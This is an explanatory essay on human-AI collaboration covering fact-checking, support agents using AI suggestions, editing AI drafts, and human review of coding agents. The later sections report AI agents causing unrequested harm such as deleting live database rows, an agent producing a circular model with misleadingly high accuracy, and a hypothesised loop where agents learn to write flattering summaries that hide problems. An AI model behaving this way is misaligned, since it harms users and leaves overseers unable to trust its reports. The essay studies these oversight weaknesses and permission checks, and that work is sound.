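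The method also needs known answers, and even the database's labels are imperfect. In a sample of 50 statements, Agarwal and colleagues disagreed with three labels and found three statements that nobody could settle from the evidence. New claims, such as those about this morning's news, have no labels. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts grade the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. An organisation can then use the grades to decide which answers to release and which to send to an expert. This approach doesn't need known answers, but if the experts share a mistaken belief, the system will treat it as correct.

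The rule for automation also counts both kinds of error equally. A platform might think it much worse to label a true statement false than to let a false one pass. Suppose the AI gives 100 statements a 20% chance of being true, and 20 of them are. An invented person who judges them makes 25 mistakes, labelling 8 true statements false and 17 false ones true. If labelling a true statement false is five times as bad, the costs are:

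| Decision | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers "false" every time | 20 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| AI answers "true" every time | 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Person decides | 25 | 8 × 5 + 17 × 1 = 57 |

An AI that always answers "false" is more accurate than the person, but the person does less harm. To account for this, a designer can redefine *V* as the average harm from people's decisions instead of their accuracy. This will usually change which cases the AI should take.

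Finally, the statements in the experiment were politically neutral, whereas *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested AI fact-checks on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while seeing fact-checks written by humans did.

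People may therefore help make a correction credible, even if they don't make it more accurate. On X's Community Notes, AI systems can now write the notes that correct misleading posts. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note appears only after enough raters with different perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. The raters are a bottleneck, but without them a sceptical reader would have less reason to believe the note.

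### How long unique knowledge stays useful

Sol's results raise the question of whether people will eventually have nothing to add. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) answer it with a model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, the person and the AI each have a set of clues about an unknown quantity, such as a house's sale price. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. If the AI has ten clues and the person knows four of them, λ is 0.4.

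A person who knows exactly which of their clues the AI already has can ignore those and add only the others. As long as they have a clue the AI lacks, they improve on it, however good it becomes. The improvement may become very small, but the person never makes the result worse.

Most people don't know which evidence they share with an AI, and they can't work it out from the two probabilities alone. Suppose half of all statements are true, and a person and an AI each give one of them a 70% chance of being true. If they used the same evidence, the combined probability should still be 70%. If their evidence was independent, it should be about 84%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that, without further information about how two calibrated forecasts are related, no rule for combining them is reliable unless it essentially follows just one of them.

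Amin and colleagues therefore also model a person who treats all of the AI's clues as new, and so counts the shared ones twice, as the radiologists did. Let *h* be the strength of the person's evidence, *a* the strength of the AI's, and *p* the strength of what everyone knew beforehand. Strength is proportional to the number of clues. The average squared errors are

AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)

person with AI: 1 / *T* + 2λ*a* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

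The second term in the lower formula is the penalty for overlap. If *p* = *h* = 1, an AI with *a* = 1 is exactly as accurate as the person. The model's formulas then give these thresholds.

| Overlap λ | Advice helps the person when *a* is above | AI alone is best when *a* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

When 10% of the AI's clues overlap with the person's, the AI needs almost six times as much evidence as the person before it does better alone than the two do together. When 60% overlap, it needs 1.2 times as much, and a weak AI makes the person do worse. At 85%, pairing them is never the best choice, because the AI alone is already better by the time its advice starts to help.

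In this model, the AI alone will eventually do better than a person who adjusts its estimate but double counts the clues they share, even if the person still knows something the AI doesn't. As the AI gets stronger, the person's own clues matter less, but the double counting keeps distorting the estimate. The person's knowledge would still be valuable to someone who could combine it correctly with the AI's.

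The model leaves out overconfidence, which was the main problem in the fact-checking experiment. People's knowledge seems to have overlapped little with the AI's, since their unaided probabilities were only weakly correlated with the AI's among statements with the same label (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The model would therefore predict that people with advice would beat an AI of similar ability, but they did no better than GPT-4o alone. This suggests that people's unique knowledge is not enough to improve on the AI if they trust that knowledge too much.

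Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays about the same when an AI gets better at using the same sources, and changes when it gains access to new ones. Giving the AI web search probably increases the overlap in fact-checking, because people already search the web. A fact-checker who has phoned a witness still has information that no search will find. The safest way to use it may be to enter what the witness said and let the AI weigh it with everything else, instead of letting the fact-checker overrule the AI. But fact-checkers who know that the AI will weigh their reports might exaggerate them to get the verdict they want. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by sending information only from the AI to the person.

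## Support agents and professionals working from AI drafts

The fact-checking volunteers had only two answers to choose from, but people who write with AI can keep one sentence of a draft and change the next, so they have more ways to improve or spoil the AI's work. In customer support, suggested replies made new agents much more productive, but the best agents' service got slightly worse. In an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, stronger models wrote better reports on their own, but people who used them did not.

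### Suggested replies during a live chat

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat, and a typical chat lasts about 40 minutes. The AI tool followed each chat and showed suggested replies only to the agent, who could send, edit or ignore them. The tool's developer had built it on GPT-3, now a very old model, and trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

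The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people ran the training sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare how agents' work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for agents without it. Managers chose who went first, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

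On average, agents solved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from about 2, mainly because they finished chats faster and handled more at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

The gains went mostly to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems.

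New agents can learn a lot from a tool trained on the best agents' chats, but the best agents have little to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may have distracted the best agents, or tempted them to send an adequate suggestion instead of writing something better. These agents followed more of the suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped.

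A randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed four weeks in which a random half of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job, could see an AI's diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Customers rated agents with the tool slightly higher, but came back with the same problem just as often. Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings beforehand, those who got the tool received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back. Top performers often slip back towards the average after a good month, but the top agents without the tool would have slipped back too.

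Alibaba's agents usually had two or three chats open at once. When the top agents used the tool, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the conversation. Ni and colleagues think the suggestions disrupted a routine that had been working well.

### What agents could do when the tool failed

The tool in the first study sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, so the researchers could see whether agents had learned from it or merely depended on it. During outages, agents who had been using the tool finished chats 15–25% faster than before they got it. The gain was larger after several months of use. It was clear among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month and absent among those who had ignored most of them. The researchers think agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

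This evidence is weaker than it looks. Chats shortened less when the tool was working, by only 10–15%, and there is no obvious reason for agents to be faster without help than with it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have been easier. The data on these chats also covered only their length, not whether the agent solved the problem.

Still, the result contrasts with that of the Polish colonoscopy study, which suggested that doctors lose skill. Many of the support agents were still learning, whereas the Polish doctors were all experienced. The same kind of help could teach beginners and make experts less careful, but neither study tested this.

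### Stronger models, similar grades

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with either no AI or one of 13 language models of varying strength, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Most came from the research platform Prolific. Participants needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and a screening survey rejected about 90% of applicants.

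The nine tasks, three for each profession, took about 26 minutes on average. One consulting task was to write a memo on how a skincare brand should respond to a viral video that blamed its cream for a rash. One analyst task was to decide from test results which of four checkout pages an online grocer should use. Experts with more than five years in the field graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for work that met a minimum standard and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

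Access to any AI raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Merali reports that each year of model progress reduced task time by about 8%.

Five of the tasks needed only analysis and writing, so the models could also do them alone. When they did, their grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. But the grades of people using the models stayed at about 4.3, however strong the model was.

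| Who did the work | Grade with the weakest models | Grade with the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3.3–3.7 | 5.0–6.0 |
| Person with AI | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Person without AI | 3.5 | 3.5 |

People and weak models did better together than either did alone. Strong models also helped people, but people using them did much worse than if they had submitted the AI's answer unchanged.

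The 8% figure and the flat grades come from different comparisons, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that better models make people faster without improving their work. Merali got the 8% by relating task time to each model's release date, counting people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The figure therefore mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model at all. The flat grades come from comparing only AI users, by their model's training compute. The next table shows both comparisons for the five analysis and writing tasks.

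| Comparison | Task time | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| By release date, including people without AI | 10.7% less per year | 0.38 points higher per year |
| By training compute, AI users only | 5% less per tenfold increase | 0.03 points lower per tenfold increase |

Newer models produced statistically significant improvements in both speed and quality under the first method (first row). The second method (second row) showed no statistically significant improvement in either from stronger models.

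Even the benefit of having any AI is clearer for quality than for speed. Average earnings per minute rose by 81%, but average task time fell by only about 6%, a drop that could be due to chance. A few very fast workers can raise average earnings per minute a lot. For example, someone who earns $15 in three minutes makes $5 a minute, about seven times the average without AI.

### Is there a human ceiling on quality?

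Merali concludes that users cap the quality of what they produce with AI, pulling strong models' work back towards their own level. A simple model of editing shows what this would require. Suppose a share *e* of the passages in a draft are flawed. An editor fixes a share *f* of the flawed passages and spoils a share *s* of the good ones. Then

flawed share after editing = *e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

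In a hypothetical example, a careful editor fixes half of the flawed passages in a draft and spoils a tenth of the good ones, while one who edits more heavily fixes three quarters of the flawed passages and spoils a quarter of the good ones.

| Flawed passages in the draft | After the careful editor | After the heavy editor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% |

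Both editors make the best draft worse, because it has few flaws to fix and many good passages to spoil. But the careful editor's final version still improves as the drafts improve. Final quality is the same for every draft only when *f* + *s* = 1, because a passage is then equally likely to end up good whether it was good or bad in the draft. This would happen if people rewrote everything in their own way or barely used the draft.

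The experiment can't distinguish these two editors. The careful editor passes on 40% of any improvement in the draft, which would raise grades by about 0.20 points per tenfold increase in compute (0.4 × 0.51). The 95% confidence interval for the assisted grades, about −0.33 to 0.27, includes this effect but rules out people passing on the full 0.51. The estimate is based on 167 pieces of work, or about 13 per model, so the average grade for any one model is uncertain by about a point either way.

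The bonus may have contributed, since nobody earned more for a 7 than for a 5. But the average grade was below 5, and someone who pasted in a strong model's answer would probably have earned the bonus within minutes. Many participants must therefore have failed to ask the model for a complete answer or failed to realise how good the answer was. They rated their own use of the AI at only 3.6 out of 5. The doctors in Goh's trial may have had a similar problem, since they used GPT-4 but scored far below what it scored alone.

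The best models averaged more than 6 when they worked alone, so the grading scale did not cause the ceiling. But the graders may have liked a chatbot's thorough, polished style. If so, an edit could lower a memo's grade without making the memo less useful.

The task design is a stronger reason for doubt. The companies were fictional, and the instructions contained nearly everything a participant could know about them. A real consultant may know that the client's chief executive hates the obvious solution. Without such private information, participants had little to add to a strong model's answer except their skill at analysis and writing.

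Merali's earlier experiment is evidence against a general ceiling. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using models of different strengths. A tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. That would be roughly 0.3 points on the later experiment's scale, just outside that experiment's confidence interval. Translators may recognise good output more easily because they can check each sentence against the original.

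*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 sessions in which people revised human-written and AI-written abstracts of scientific papers. The editors earned more if reviewers accepted the result. They improved the weakest passages but tended to make the strongest ones worse, and language models showed the same pattern when they edited abstracts. Some of this is statistical, because the researchers scored the text with automatic measures such as sentence structure, and almost any change to a passage with an unusually high score will lower it. The finding suggests that editors, human or AI, need a reason to change a good passage.

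### Advertisements that the AI edited

An advertising experiment seems to support the same conclusion, although in this case AI edited people's work. Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared image advertisements for beauty products made by human experts, made by experts and then modified by AI, and made entirely by AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the fully AI-made advertisements got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' versions, while the AI-modified ones did not do significantly better than the experts' originals.

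The modifications included new backgrounds or faces, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, and viewers found the results less realistic. The paper's abstract, in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), suggests that working within an existing design limited what the AI could do. The AI did best when it could also redesign the product's packaging, so the comparison is less useful to a company that can't change its packaging.

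The experiment therefore shows that AI can fail to improve a person's work. As Kahn (2025) points out in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, the researchers did not test whether a person would improve or spoil an advertisement that AI had made.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a field experiment on X that compared advertisements people made with an AI to ones they made with another person. The two kinds got clicks at nearly the same rate over about 4.9 million views. But the experiment included no advertisements made by AI alone, so it can't show whether the people helped.

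*AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion views on an advertising platform, found that AI-made images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look AI-made. A person could therefore add value by rejecting the images that look artificial, without editing any. In the NYU and Emory experiment, telling viewers that AI had been involved also cut clicks by up to 31.5%, which would more than cancel the 19% gain.

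### Knowing what to keep

The difference in skill between the worker and the AI explains much of the customer-support results. Suggestions based on the best agents' work could help new agents a lot but the best agents only a little. That difference can't explain Merali's results, though, where people with the strongest models had the most to gain but did no better than people with weak ones.

Timing may be part of the explanation. A support agent gets a suggestion for one reply and soon sees how the customer responds, which gives the agent a chance to learn which suggestions work. A consultant may get a whole memo at once and hear nothing until after handing it in. However, none of these studies compared giving the same advice during the work with giving it beforehand, and Alibaba's best agents got worse even with suggestions during the chat.

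An explanation based on workers' ability to tell good output from bad fits more of the evidence. Keeping the AI's text is the right choice only when the text is good. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which consultants used AI on a problem beyond its ability. They were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation than consultants without AI, and those who kept more of the AI's text tended to do worse. Their answers nevertheless looked better to readers. Someone who had learned from Merali's experiment to leave AI drafts alone would have done badly on this task.

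Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals face this difficulty with a more recent AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not show who had left, which was stated in the instructions. When the researchers gave the agent the task without further guidance, it invented a rule for who counted as having left, then predicted who met the rule from the same facts the rule used, so its accuracy of about 90% did not show that it could predict who would leave.

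Of the 15 participants who handed in a working model, 11 had made this mistake. Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in something invalid. Experts more often divided the task into steps and questioned the agent's assumptions, but they finished less of it. The study had only 20 participants, so these patterns are tentative. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better.

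To find out whether its staff improve AI drafts, a company can have experts grade a random sample before and after editing, without telling them which version is which. If the edited versions score no higher, routine editing may be a waste of time. The company should count serious errors separately, because a reviewer who slightly lowers the average grade by rewording good paragraphs may still be worth keeping if they catch an invented figure that would have lost the company a client.

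## Coding agents that wait for human attention

In Merali's experiment, each person worked with an AI on one task at a time. A programmer with several coding agents gets questions and finished work from them all day, and an agent that needs an answer stops until the programmer responds. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents working with employees spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. But faster answers could easily be worse. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

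### From a goal to a pull request

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website. The agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan, which the programmer can accept or send back. Then it edits files and runs commands, sometimes stopping at a permission prompt until the programmer approves the next command. Finally, it returns the new code for review, often as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that someone checks before they become part of the program.

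Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and each exchange produced 2,400 words of output. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Permission prompts are therefore mostly about execution, which people have largely handed over to the agent.

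### How long the agents wait

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions, which an employee directs, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. The same study found that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

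It is unclear whether that share includes nights, which could change its meaning a great deal. Suppose an agent works for two hours and waits one hour for answers during the day, then finishes at 6 p.m. and gets no reply until 9 a.m. The agent waited for 16 of 18 hours (89%) if the night counts, but only one of three (33%) if it doesn't.

As a rough check, the six-to-one ratio comes to 240 agent hours per employee over a 40-hour week. If those are hours of active work, and agents are active only 20% of the time, the average employee has 1,200 hours of open sessions a week. That would be 30 sessions open throughout the working day, or about seven open day and night. Thirty is a lot for one person to follow, so many sessions probably stay open overnight. If the 240 hours instead include waiting, the agents did only about 48 hours of active work per employee, not much more than the employee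 did.

### What a faster agent can't speed up

Suppose a task needs 30 minutes of agent time and 10 minutes of human review. If the agent becomes *s* times as fast and the review takes as long as before,

overall speed-up = (30 + 10) / (30/*s* + 10).

An agent that works twice as fast makes the whole task 1.6 times as fast, and one that works ten times as fast makes it about 3.1 times as fast. Even an agent that finished instantly would leave the 10 minutes of review, so speeding up the agent can make the task at most four times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. With the agent that is ten times as fast, halving the review time would cut the task to 8 minutes, less than the 10 minutes it would take with an instant agent and the full review.

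Running several agents at once gets more tasks done, but only until the reviewer has no free time. Each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of review, so with perfect timing, four agents would keep this reviewer busy and the reviewer would complete six tasks an hour. With 15 agents, the reviewer would still complete six tasks an hour, but each agent would spend two hours waiting or under review after every 30 minutes of work, so it would be idle 80% of the time.

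A high idle share can just mean that people have opened more agents than they can keep up with. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the Anthropic study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs far less than a waiting employee, so the delay to the work is a better measure of the problem than the agent's idle time.

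Coding agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which one agent managed others as they built 11 features for a phone app. An agent approved the plans and two AI reviewers checked the code, but the model was active for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. Running tests and building the app also take time. After some process changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

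### The reviewer's queue

Work often waits even when the reviewer has enough time for all of it. In the simplest model of a queue, items arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and one reviewer can clear an average of *μ* an hour. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

A reviewer who takes 10 minutes per item can clear six an hour.

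| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3.3 hours |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 5.7 an hour adds 14% to the work but more than triples the delay, because items sometimes arrive in bunches and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has almost no slack to catch up. At six or more an hour, the queue would keep growing.

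The model assumes review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, items would spend half as long waiting for their turn. It also assumes new work keeps arriving however long the queue is, which suits a team reviewer who receives code from many colleagues. But a programmer with eight agents can have at most eight waiting, because a waiting agent produces nothing new.

These delays give a busy reviewer a strong incentive to hurry. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, cutting each review from 10 minutes to about 8.6 would raise the reviewer's capacity to seven an hour and reduce the average delay from 3.3 hours to 46 minutes. Everyone would notice the shorter delay, but any extra mistakes might take weeks to appear.

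Reviewing urgent items first would shorten their wait without making the reviewer work faster. Suppose five items arrive an hour and a tenth of them are urgent. If the reviewer takes items in order of arrival, each waits 50 minutes on average before its review starts. If urgent items go first, they wait an average of 9 minutes and the others wait 55. But this requires knowing which items are urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Some Anthropic employees have tried using another agent to sort the requests.

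### More code than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department, along with the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
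| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading all of the agents' output would take non-technical employees as a whole about half the work week. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. These hours are only a rough guide to how much reviewing people would need to do. Nobody needs to read everything, since agents also write notes and intermediate steps that don't affect the final product, but checking code usually takes longer than reading the same number of words of prose.

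According to Dominguez, engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to the code) as in December 2025. If an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' commits, reviewing each one as carefully would now take about 20 hours. Commits vary in size, so the increase in review time could be smaller. Unless engineers spend much more of their week on review, they have to look at each change less closely or let an agent do some of the checking.

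Dominguez reports that engineers removed or reverted agent-written code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The study therefore found no sign that agent-written code was worse, but reverts reflect only the problems that someone noticed. Even at an equal rate, five times as many changes would mean five times as many to undo.

Employees are also using agents to manage other agents. This "meta-work" includes writing specifications for groups of agents, having one agent review another's output and building tools to monitor them. It grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Because these are shares of sessions, they don't show how many hours employees spent on it.

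Anthropic may be a poor guide to other companies, because it makes the agents and has organised much of its work around them. It also benefits if people believe its agents are very productive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. A company that adds agents but keeps its old review process may therefore gain less than Anthropic did.

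### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

A person who gets many requests for approval, most of them unimportant, may stop reading them. This approval fatigue is the counterpart of alert fatigue in hospitals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully and often click through the prompts.

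Like a high override rate for drug alerts, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if dangerous commands are rare.

The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan contains many choices and a prompt usually contains one. Suppose a plan involves 16 separate choices, and the user would object to each of them 3% of the time, the same rate as for a permission prompt. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, so people could reject 39% of plans without giving each choice any more attention. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is unsafe.

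Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and most of those rules allow almost anything. Commands allowed in either way run without a person's approval, even if the company believes that its programmers approve each one.

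### One dangerous command

To test how well people use permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

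The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that decides whether an agent's action can go ahead, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The published counts show how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

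The check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. If either the check or the tester could stop a command, the total would have risen to 943, or 89.6%. Even that gain of six assumes that testers would stay just as alert when they knew software was also checking. The testers refused only 5% of the commands the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. Part of this apparent approval fatigue could instead reflect differences between the testers, unless the vendor chose the timing of the command at random. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who approve everything quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

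Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can't explain most of those failures, and showing fewer prompts of the same kind wouldn't prevent them. Many testers may not have read the commands.

They also had little reason to be careful, because the project wasn't theirs and a mistake couldn't delete their files or lose them a client. A programmer working on a company's payment system might be much more careful. But that programmer may also have approved thousands of harmless prompts over several months, and nobody is watching to see whether they read the next one.

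Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The article doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands. Without that rate, the 89% is hard to judge, because a check that blocked everything would stop 100%. The software company Gusto found that the check had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure includes both useful and mistaken blocks.

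Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

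Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people manually review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Auto mode is a form of selective automation, because software decides the routine cases and the agent can ask a person about some of the cases the software blocks. This leaves people more time for the remaining decisions. A programmer with 30 minutes a day for approvals can spend 18 seconds on each of 100 prompts, which may not be enough to work out what a command does, or 6 minutes on each of five plans, which is enough to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

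Grouping decisions also saves waiting time. Suppose an agent with 30 minutes of work stops six times, and the programmer takes 5 minutes to answer each time. The task takes an hour, but with a single stop it would take 35 minutes. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't, although companies and programmers already keen on agents may have adopted it sooner.

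People can also miss more details when they approve a larger decision. A programmer who approves a plan to "clean up old files" hasn't necessarily approved deleting a particular folder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Companies that rely more on plans have a greater need to check that the agent followed them.

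When a person should review an agent's action depends on whether the action can be undone. A reviewer can check 20 edited files together at the end, because the live program hasn't changed yet, but a database deletion has to be reviewed before it happens. It is probably best for people to approve the plan and the finished code, for software to check the steps in between, and for the agent to stop for a person's approval before the few steps that are both serious and irreversible.

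### How much the person needs to know

People who make fewer but larger decisions need to understand the work. In its analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. A session counted as a "verified success" if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests.

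| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These comparisons adjust for the type and estimated value of the work, among other factors. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a company may not need its best expert to direct every agent. Being a programmer mattered less, as people in software jobs had verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%.

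A typical instruction from an expert also set off more actions than one from a novice, 12 compared with five. If human attention limits how much agents can do, someone who gives clear instructions gets more work from agents for the same amount of attention.

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of low expertise was that Claude often had to correct the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

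In a small study by Ma and colleagues, experts questioned an agent's assumptions more often but finished less of the task, which suggests that expertise doesn't always save time. Expertise in one area also may not transfer to another. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who relied too heavily on an agent when working in a programming language new to them.

There is still little independent evidence on how programmers review agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, says that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that researchers have only begun to look at what people do in real settings. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands also used an artificial task.

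### Keeping the reviewer capable

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing away the abilities needed to supervise agents. The person has to pursue their own goal while following a long plan, judging each step and foreseeing what could go wrong. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on quick judgements and struggle to return to careful thought when an unusual request appears. Over the longer term, they also get less practice at the work itself. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation, applied to software that can do far more than a 1980s factory control system.

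The paper also describes a feedback loop as a possible failure, but does not measure it. If developers treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well, they may train it to produce whatever tired people approve. A confident, simplified summary might win approval more easily than one that reports a problem, and the next version of the agent would write more summaries like it.

The evidence is stronger for short-term effects than for lasting harm. A fall from 17% to 5% within a session could be fatigue that a break would cure. For lasting effects, the paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and on early findings such as weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. None of this shows that programmers get worse at supervising agents over the years. In Kenya, clinicians' first drafts seemed to improve while an AI was checking their work.

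The supply of experienced reviewers could shrink even if nobody loses any skill. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and Hochstein notes that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic also asked how people will maintain their technical expertise.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures to keep reviewers capable:

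- People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of its changes together.
- Software checks the properties that don't need human judgement.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.
- Employers stop rewarding reviewers for the volume they approve.

Some of these measures take time, which matters when the reviewer is already a bottleneck. In the queue with five arrivals an hour, suppose that writing down a view first adds one minute to each 10-minute review. The reviewer's capacity falls from 6 to about 5.5 items an hour, and the average delay rises from 1 hour to 2.2 hours. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, the reviewer would never catch up. A company that wants more careful reviews therefore has to hire more reviewers or send people fewer items, which is another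 reason to ask them for fewer and larger decisions.

But a programmer who no longer sees routine steps may know too little about the session when the agent finally asks for help. Anthropic's experiment measured whether people refuse a bad command, so it can't show how well they would take over a task after hours away.

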